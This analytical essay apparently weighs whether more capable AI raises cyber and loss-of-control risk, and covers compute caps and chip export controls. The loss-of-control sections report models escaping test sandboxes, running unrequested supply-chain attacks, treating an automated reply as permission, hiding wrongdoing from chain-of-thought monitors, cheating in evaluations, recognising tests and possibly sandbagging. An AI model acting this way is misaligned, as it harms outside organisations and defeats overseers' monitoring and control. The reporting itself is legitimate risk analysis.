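Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the advantage between attackers and defenders can change as both sides spend more. If the advantage were fixed, an attacker who had to spend $3 million to beat $1 million of defences could beat $2 million of defences with $6 million. But a country that builds a wall along half its border gains little, because an invader can go round it. Building the second half costs the same as the first and adds far more protection.

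They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each at random. An attacker gains only from flaws that the defenders have missed, and the expected number of those is

A × (1 − D ÷ N)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attackers will know about 9 that the defenders don't, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each side finds 50, that number rises to about 25. But if each side finds 90, it is about 9 again, because the defenders have missed so few. Better search tools work like extra spending by both sides, so they should help attackers at first and defenders later.

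The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little from looking for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. This fits the model when both sides have found only a few flaws, but not once defenders can find most of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody introduces new flaws, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. The first is probably too favourable to attackers, because automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, especially if both sides use the same AI model. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws and 40 are the same, the attackers have 10 to themselves, instead of the 25 expected if the discoveries were unrelated. The second assumption is too favourable to defenders, because companies constantly release new software and AI helps them write more of it.

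Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation could favour either attackers or defenders in the short term. In the long term, they expect it to favour defenders decisively, if automated tools let defenders find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

### Repair, old systems and early access

This model treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. In practice somebody also has to write a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. The model is easy to extend. If defenders repair only a share *r* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the number that attackers can use is

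A × (1 − r × D ÷ N)

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair 90% | Usable if they repair 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 75 | 19 | 24 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, better tools never start to favour them, because the number of flaws attackers can exploit keeps rising until both sides have found everything. The long-term advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain therefore depends on repairing flaws as well as finding them.

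AI speeds up some parts of fixing software more than others. Suppose a software company publishes a security patch, criminals need 10 days to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it, and a hospital takes 30 days to install it. The hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day and the hospital's to 25, the hospital is exposed for 24 days. AI saves the hospital's technicians only five days because most of their delay comes from testing the patch on medical equipment and waiting for a night when they can switch the equipment off. A company that installs patches automatically within 12 hours is safe from this kind of attack in both cases.

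Some old systems never get repairs because their makers have stopped supporting them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to take systems offline if they can't scan, repair or monitor them, and to deal with vulnerabilities in the rest within hours instead of days. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Many organisations have had years to follow it and haven't, which is a good reason to doubt that they all will now.

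The outcome also depends on who gets a new model first. Suppose people with the model find 60 of the 100 flaws, people without it find 20, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers are then left with 8 usable flaws (20 × 0.4) if only defenders have the model, and 48 (60 × 0.8) if only attackers have it.

Developers can give defenders this head start by restricting access. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. But the head start is short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six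 to ten months for most of 2025.

Attackers may not have to wait that long if they can get round a closed model's safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way past safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the testers found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and several hours is not much of an obstacle to a professional criminal.

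### What the models can do in tests

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, or about 5.9 times a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

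It is hard to say how much better. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Experts timed themselves on only a little over a third of all the tasks, so the other task lengths are estimates. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task to keep its results comparable over the years, which understates what the models can do.

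AISI also tests models on whole simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, as AISI reported. Later results came quickly:

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
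|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

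(GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth attempt, which an unrelated technical fault cut short, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.)

The first two networks had no active defences, and the models began with access to them. Zero Energy is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with stronger security and no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models had to find the network's weaknesses themselves, and they designed experiments and built tools to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

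These results measure capability rather than harm, and the test differed from a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that, unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might be able to steer them past problems they couldn't solve alone.

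Even so, the NCSC thinks the simulated network is probably more secure than many real ones. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the agency considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks, though defenders who responded in time could detect the attacks. The result is therefore most worrying for organisations with nobody to respond.

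### A model of expected damage

To get from test scores to harm, one has to estimate how many attackers will use the models, and what they will do with them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempt this for nine kinds of attack. For each, they calculate

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

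If AI raised each of these four numbers by 20%, the damage would roughly double (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07).

Researchers using the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* compare each attack with and without AI. Their figures for attacks without AI come mostly from the years before criminals used it widely.

They then ask how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular problems in two public tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. They consider both the best AI available in 2025, when the leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and a model that can reliably solve every problem in both tests.

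A Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, connects the test results to the damage. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the network multiplies together each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With five steps at 80% each, for example, an attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 85%, that rises to 44%. A computer repeats the calculation many times with different values from the experts' ranges, which produces a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

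The results for the AI of 2025 were:

| Attackers | Target | Change in expected damage from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs using fraudulent emails | Small and medium-sized companies, regional banks | Largest rise |
| Small groups stealing data for extortion | Clinics, law firms, schools | Rise, though attacks were no likelier to succeed |
| Small groups selling stolen passwords | Small and medium-sized companies | Rise |
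| Criminal syndicates knocking services offline | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Rise |
| Criminal syndicates using ransomware | Small and medium-sized companies | Rise |
| Criminal syndicates using ransomware | Large companies | Fall |
| Highly capable saboteurs | A regional electricity company | Rise |
| Highly capable saboteurs | A large electricity company | Rise |
| A leading state's best spies | A weapons manufacturer | Fall |

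Expected damage rose in seven of the nine cases, and the estimates were higher still with the more capable AI. The decreases in the other two are probably not real. Murray and colleagues used human experts only for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight cases, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts. Claude's answers sometimes included the argument that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker, but its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which excluded some of the most damaging possibilities and lowered the average.

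In the one case that allowed a comparison, the nine human experts expected a much larger increase than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. If they were right, Claude's other eight estimates may be far too low. But the experts weren't reliable either. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

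The calculation's main weakness is that it leaves out how defenders would respond. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster, which is plausible, but defenders would still respond, only more slowly. In the first section's invented country, such a calculation would include the $100 million that attackers added and leave out the $90 million that defenders prevented. The calculation also assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, with no working safeguards. So these are estimates of uplift under conditions that favour attackers, and we can't use them to determine whether net risk rises. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

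Comparing targets is more useful, because the same omission affects the results for both smaller and large companies. In Murray and colleagues' model, AI greatly increased the number of successful ransomware attacks on smaller companies but only slightly increased those on large ones. The prices in AISI's latest test also suggest that AI helps more with attacks on easier targets. Murray and colleagues assume that a small criminal group has about $10,000 to spend on an operation. That budget would cover nearly 60 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, at $168 each, if the group could get a similar model without safeguards, so it wouldn't need to pick a difficult target.

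### Evidence from real attacks and repairs

Attackers use AI. A Chinese state-sponsored group misused Claude Code in 2025, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions an analysis that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. In late 2026, an attack that Engadget describes as AI-powered took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. Models can also get into real companies, as OpenAI's own agents did in July, although no criminal was directing them.

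None of this shows how much harm AI has added, because the same attackers might have succeeded without it, perhaps a week later. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* noted in 2025 that there was little data on harm directly attributable to AI.

Total losses from cybercrime are a poor way to detect AI's effect. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and payments to ransomware gangs can vary greatly from year to year. If losses were $400 billion a year and normally rose or fell by 10%, an extra $20 billion due to AI would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Counts of ransomware attacks are also hard to compare over time because gangs change their methods. The Clop group used to steal victims' data and lock their files, but now it increasingly just steals the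 data, so the trend depends partly on whether data theft alone counts as ransomware.

The time between a flaw's publication and the first attack on it should be a better guide, since speed is among the things AI changes most directly. A sudden drop soon after a capable model's release would be some evidence that AI was speeding up attacks. The evidence would be stronger if the drop were largest for the kinds of flaw the model is best at exploiting, because a general increase in criminal activity wouldn't produce that pattern.

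Counts of repaired flaws, by contrast, make defence look better than it is. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and Google DeepMind's Big Sleep had already found a previously unknown flaw. But repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used it, and only on computers whose owners install the repair.

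Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is good evidence that selling access to such a capability does not immediately lead to disaster, but weak evidence about smaller increases in harm, which nobody would notice without looking for them. It is also weak evidence about the models that solved Zero Energy, which are considerably stronger than GPT-5.5.

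### The short term and the long term

More capable models probably add net risk for poorly defended targets over the next few years. Small companies, hospitals and local governments often have old systems, are slow to fix security flaws, and have nobody watching the network at night. Attacks that once needed a skilled team are becoming cheap enough to try on all of them. This assessment rests more on tests and expert judgement than on measured losses.

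The effect on well-defended targets is harder to predict. They can install security patches within hours, and some of them get new models before criminals do. Zero Energy suggests that a carefully built network is no longer enough by itself, but nobody has published a comparable test against a good security team, which may well have its own AI. It is reasonable to expect little change in their net risk in the short term, though it could turn out much higher or lower.

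In the long term, well-defended organisations should gain. A developer that can use the best available model to find flaws in its code before release has an advantage no attacker can match, provided it doesn't write new flaws faster than it removes old ones. Poorly defended organisations will benefit only if somebody else does the work for them, for instance by updating their software automatically or hosting their systems in the cloud. Organisations that keep using software nobody maintains will become easier to attack with every new model.

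The next step in frontier AI capability will probably add net risk in cybersecurity, because poorly defended organisations far outnumber well-defended ones. Unlike in biology, later steps could plausibly reduce that risk.

This makes a permanent compute cap risky. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number of flaws that only attackers find peaks at 25, when each side can find half of all flaws. A cap at that midpoint would keep the number there, whereas weaker or stronger tools would lower it. A temporary delay is easier to justify, but only if people use it to repair flaws. If defenders repaired 90% of the flaws they found instead of half, the number of usable flaws at the midpoint would fall from 38 to 28 without any change in the AI models. Giving defenders early access to new models would have a similar effect, and a government could require developers to do that without limiting their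 compute.

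## Loss of control: whether better-behaved models can carry more risk

Criminals and spies intend the damage they do, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into other companies in July 2026. After an incident like that, a developer can train its next model to behave better, and by developers' own measurements this has worked quite well. But a better-behaved model can do more harm than the one it replaces, because people may use it much more and trust it with more important work.

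### Use, failure and damage

The expected harm from a model that acts against its developers' or users' intentions is

expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action goes wrong × damage per failure

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a year. The company then buys a new model that fails half as often. Because it works so well, the company gives it five times as many tasks and lets it into more important systems, where each failure does twice as much damage.

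| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1 million | 5 million | 5 times |
| Chance that a task goes wrong | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| Failures a year | 100 | 250 | 2.5 times |
| Damage per failure | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 times |
| Expected harm a year | $1 million | $5 million | 5 times |

The new model is more reliable, but expected harm still rises fivefold. The failure rate would have had to fall tenfold to keep expected harm at $1 million.

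If the company had used the new model only for the old model's work, expected harm would have halved. It rose instead because the new model was given more tasks and more access. If employees used to do those other 4 million tasks, the new model also prevents the harm some of them caused through theft, sabotage or expensive mistakes. It then adds net risk only if that harm came to less than $4 million a year.

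An average like this is a fair guide to ordinary accidents, but it is little help in judging the risk of a failure that permanently ended human control. Such a failure would matter more than all the others together, and nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting small failures.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Better training makes attempts less likely, but greater ability tends to make them more likely to succeed unless the safeguards also improve.

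Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released. It still rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was more capable, worked with less supervision and was better at getting round restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts Anthropic's comparison of the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in greater danger, since people trust an expert with harder climbs.

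The rating was higher partly because the evidence was weaker. Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that people had used its earlier models heavily without finding signs of hidden goals. But Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases, so Anthropic gave that experience less weight. A large gain in capability can therefore raise the estimated risk even if the new model behaves perfectly in every test.

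The rating covers a narrower danger than the formula above. It applies only when a model uses its access inside a powerful organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

Anthropic's risk ratings moved only slightly during the year. In February, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, first rated the risk "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" about two weeks later. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, the risk from Opus 5 in July was also "very low", though higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in mid-August,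 according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary. It released Opus 5.5 after this change, in late September.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this change to increased uncertainty after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had learned that it understood its existing models less well than it thought. The change doesn't necessarily mean that newer models had become more dangerous, because the August report covered February to July, when Anthropic was already using models whose risk it had rated "very low". It is therefore weak evidence that capability adds risk, and better evidence that the earlier ratings were overconfident.

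The ratings are also given in words rather than numbers, so a risk could double and still be rated "low". Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's risk assessments are based on "vibes", although he tentatively agrees that "low" is right for Mythos 5.2, the version released in November.

Meanwhile, the models' measured behaviour improved a great deal. Anthropic tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything else. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

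| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by a factor of almost 13 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If the failure rate in real use fell as much, the amount of use multiplied by the damage per failure would have to grow about thirteenfold to cancel the improvement.

It is unclear whether they fell as much. The newest Fable and Mythos models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 were as inclined to escape as Mythos 5 but behaved well whenever it recognised a test, it would have to recognise about 92% of the tests in which it would otherwise have escaped to produce the whole improvement. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, though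 a model may also recognise a test without saying so.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra similarly calls the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its own internal programming tasks with each model and counted the more serious cases of misaligned behaviour. Astra had 34 and Sol had 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. At these rates, the total number of such cases would rise if OpenAI gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as Sol.

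Astra's failures may also be harder to catch. OpenAI found it better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitoring systems read, and less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. These findings come mainly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they are stronger evidence of its ability to do so than of its tendency to. A model that fails less often can still have more undetected failures if monitors catch a smaller share of them. For example, if monitors catch 90 of one model's 100 failures but only 35 of the next model's 50, the number of undetected failures rises from 10 to 15.

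AISI's result looks like the opposite of OpenAI's. AISI gave a pre-release version of Astra a security test in a simulated environment and watched whether the model attacked software outside the test's scope. These unrequested attacks were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

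Some of this gap may reflect the models' different abilities. The results would have been much the same if both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, with Sol succeeding in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, and no attack touched a live system. AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might attack if it thinks nobody will be hurt, or behave well if it thinks somebody is grading it. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use, although AISI thinks the model might attempt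 something similar outside a simulation.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

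OpenAI's own test of overstepping had the opposite result. OpenAI recreated the circumstances of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran both models without their usual safeguards. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of runs and Astra in none. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI had trained Astra to avoid a failure it already knew about, and that this training didn't carry over to AISI's test. AISI says past incidents are useful for designing tests, but that finding new kinds of failure remains unsolved. A developer can therefore fix known failures quickly without giving much reassurance about unknown ones.

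In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If a new model fails as often as its predecessor but can do more damage, expected harm rises unless safeguards compensate. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

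### Capability or deployment

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations. In July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI later confirmed that agents from one of its internal tests were responsible. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and eventually counted four incidents. On 28 July, AISI found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, mostly with Mythos 5 and sometimes with Sol. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics.

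Much of this is due to how the tests were set up. Anthropic says the same partner built all four evaluations that went wrong. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that customers get. When a model attacks a real company that it believes is imaginary, the attack reveals less about its intentions than a knowing attack would, but the company is still harmed.

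AISI's case was different because the internet access was intentional. As its *Incident Report* explains, AISI tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. It had also disabled some safety filters. Neither model was on sale in the form AISI tested.

Proper isolation would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents without making the models any less capable. A model too weak to break into anything would also have done no harm in the same badly configured test. Because the harm depended on both the models' capability and the poor isolation, there is no good way to say what percentage each one caused. It is more useful to ask which would be easier to change, and for these incidents it was clearly the testing.

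Narayanan and Kapoor are right that developers can limit a model's power without limiting its capability, but the necessary controls get harder to build as capability grows. AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

More capable models don't necessarily misbehave more often. AISI also measured how often models cheated in its cyber evaluations without being prompted to. The news site The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training techniques made a substantial difference. This is good news about one factor in the formula, but only weak evidence against Greenblatt's fear of strategic deception, since AISI says that cheating doesn't necessarily involve an intention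 to deceive.

Better models can also help people supervise other models. When Anthropic searched its records for further incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken one person more than 380 years of full-time work. The search found no other cases as severe as the four.

Models could also do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Mowshowitz reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research and development by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to three times. Alignment research may speed up as much, but the next generation of models would also arrive sooner, as in Carlsmith's argument from time. Greenblatt guessed that, without special precautions, the danger at a threefold speed-up would equal a 0.25% chance of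 AI takeover.

A model used for safety research might also quietly do worse work than it could, which is the first danger Anthropic lists in its April update. People can check some results, such as a repaired test environment or a monitor that catches planted examples of bad behaviour, without trusting the model that produced them. Vaguer results, such as a judgement that a new training method is safe, would be harder to check.

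The next step in frontier capability probably adds loss-of-control risk if developers respond by giving models more work, more access and less supervision. Better training could more than offset this for everyday failures, and the sandbox results suggest it sometimes does. Nobody has comparable evidence about rare, catastrophic failures, so the size of the change in risk is much less certain than its direction.

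### Risk compensation

Developers may give a model more work and access because it is safer. Economists call this *risk compensation*. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, though many later studies of other safety measures found little or no such effect. Philip Trammell, an economist who co-developed the growth model discussed earlier, has worked out when the same thing could happen with AI.

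In a simple version of his model, a developer chooses how capable a system to release. Call its capability *C* and the amount of safety work *S*. The chance that the system causes no catastrophe is

e^(−C ÷ S)

so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is a catastrophe, the developer gets nothing. If there isn't, it gets the benefits of the system, *C*, plus the value of life without AI, *k*. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

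e^(−C ÷ S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the second term by a proportion 1 ÷ (C + k) and lowers the first by a proportion 1 ÷ S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives C = S − k. (If *S* is smaller than *k*, it releases nothing.) With *k* set to 1, the results are:

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of catastrophe | Capability chosen if it can't exceed 1 | Chance of catastrophe |
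|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 1 | 10% |

Without a limit on capability, more safety work leads to more danger. The developer accepts the extra danger in exchange for larger benefits, which is reasonable by its own standards. If *k* were zero, meaning the developer thought life without AI was no better than a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 63% regardless of the amount of safety work.

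The last two columns show why this doesn't happen everywhere. Early aeroplanes were so dangerous that hardly anyone flew, so making them safer must at first have led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers would have gained very little from more reckless flying. Once extra capability stops being useful, or a law forbids it, a developer can no longer trade safety for capability, so further safety work reduces the danger.

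Trammell didn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. Its size depends on how much developers are holding back for safety. A company that already builds and sells the most capable system it can won't speed up because the system has become safer. Trammell suspected that safety concerns weren't holding developers back much but thought this could change once systems offered enormous benefits along with serious dangers. Some safety research might have the opposite effect, since a test that reveals a danger can make a developer more cautious.

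Anthropic's releases suggest that at least some compensation now takes place. In April, the company made Mythos Preview available only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards against misuse. Safeguards therefore increased the number of people using a very capable model. Whether they made the world safer overall depends on how well they work and how much harm the wider use does.

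The model also shows a weakness in rules like Amodei's, which require safety to keep up with capability. If keeping up means doubling safety work whenever capability doubles, *C* ÷ *S* stays the same. Each new system is then as likely to cause a catastrophe as the last, and the total risk grows with every generation. To reduce the risk, a regulator would have to make safety improve faster than capability. A compute cap could help by limiting capability while safety work continued, though gains in algorithmic efficiency would weaken the cap over time.

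## Rivals, evasion and concentrated power

The developer in Trammell's model has no competitors. A real developer that accepts a limit on its compute may find that somebody else builds the more capable system anyway, perhaps with less care. A limit's effect can leak away by four routes:

1. *Other firms.* Competitors in the same country do what the restricted company has stopped doing.
2. *Other countries.* Developers beyond the government's reach carry on as before.
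3. *Smuggled or rented chips.* Restricted developers get hardware illegally, or pay to use chips in a country where the rule doesn't apply.
4. *Research.* Restricted developers find ways to get the same capability from fewer chips.

A law that covers every large developer in a country mostly stops other firms from pressing ahead when one slows down. A company acting alone can't do that. If it is ahead, it can do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which means using its lead time for safety work, but an eight-month lead gives it only eight months. It could also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone, though the companies still racing would remain as dangerous as before.

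### What chip controls did to China's compute

The best evidence on the other three routes comes from American controls on chips for China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, and tightened the restrictions a year later. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with them and sold China almost $18 billion worth before the department required licences for it too in April 2025.

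Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had taken computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute, and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the chips reported in indictments and press investigations as diverted from their official supply chain, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both methods involve a lot of guessing. Epoch thinks investigators might have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling. For 2024 alone,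 CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips. That would be 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

If smugglers supplied a third of China's compute, they could have undone more or less than a third of the controls' effect, depending on how much compute China would have had without the controls. Epoch's figures imply that China got the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s by legal purchase or from its own factories. If it would have had 5 million without the controls, the controls removed 3.8 million and smugglers restored 660,000, or about 17% of the loss. If it would have had only 2.5 million, the controls removed 1.3 million and smugglers restored about 51% of the loss.

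Chinese demand seems to have been far above supply, though nobody knows by how much. Companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Most of these chips are at least as fast as an H100, so the requests came to nearly twice China's entire stock at the end of 2025. Companies may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to get only part of it. Smuggled chips can cost up to twice the manufacturer's price, so a buyer with a fixed budget may get only half as many.

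Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allowed. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia* that the Institute for Progress expects rented chips to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

### The rules in late 2026

Washington has loosened the controls on sales to China while tightening those on other routes. The approvals for nearly 880,000 chips, mentioned in the first section, were a large relaxation on paper. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a forum post, estimates that 700,000 to 900,000 H200s would provide about three times as much compute as Chinese companies would otherwise add. But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce official said in July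 that very few had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped.

The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of the measure that American export law uses, and an H100 counts for 15,832 units, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion.

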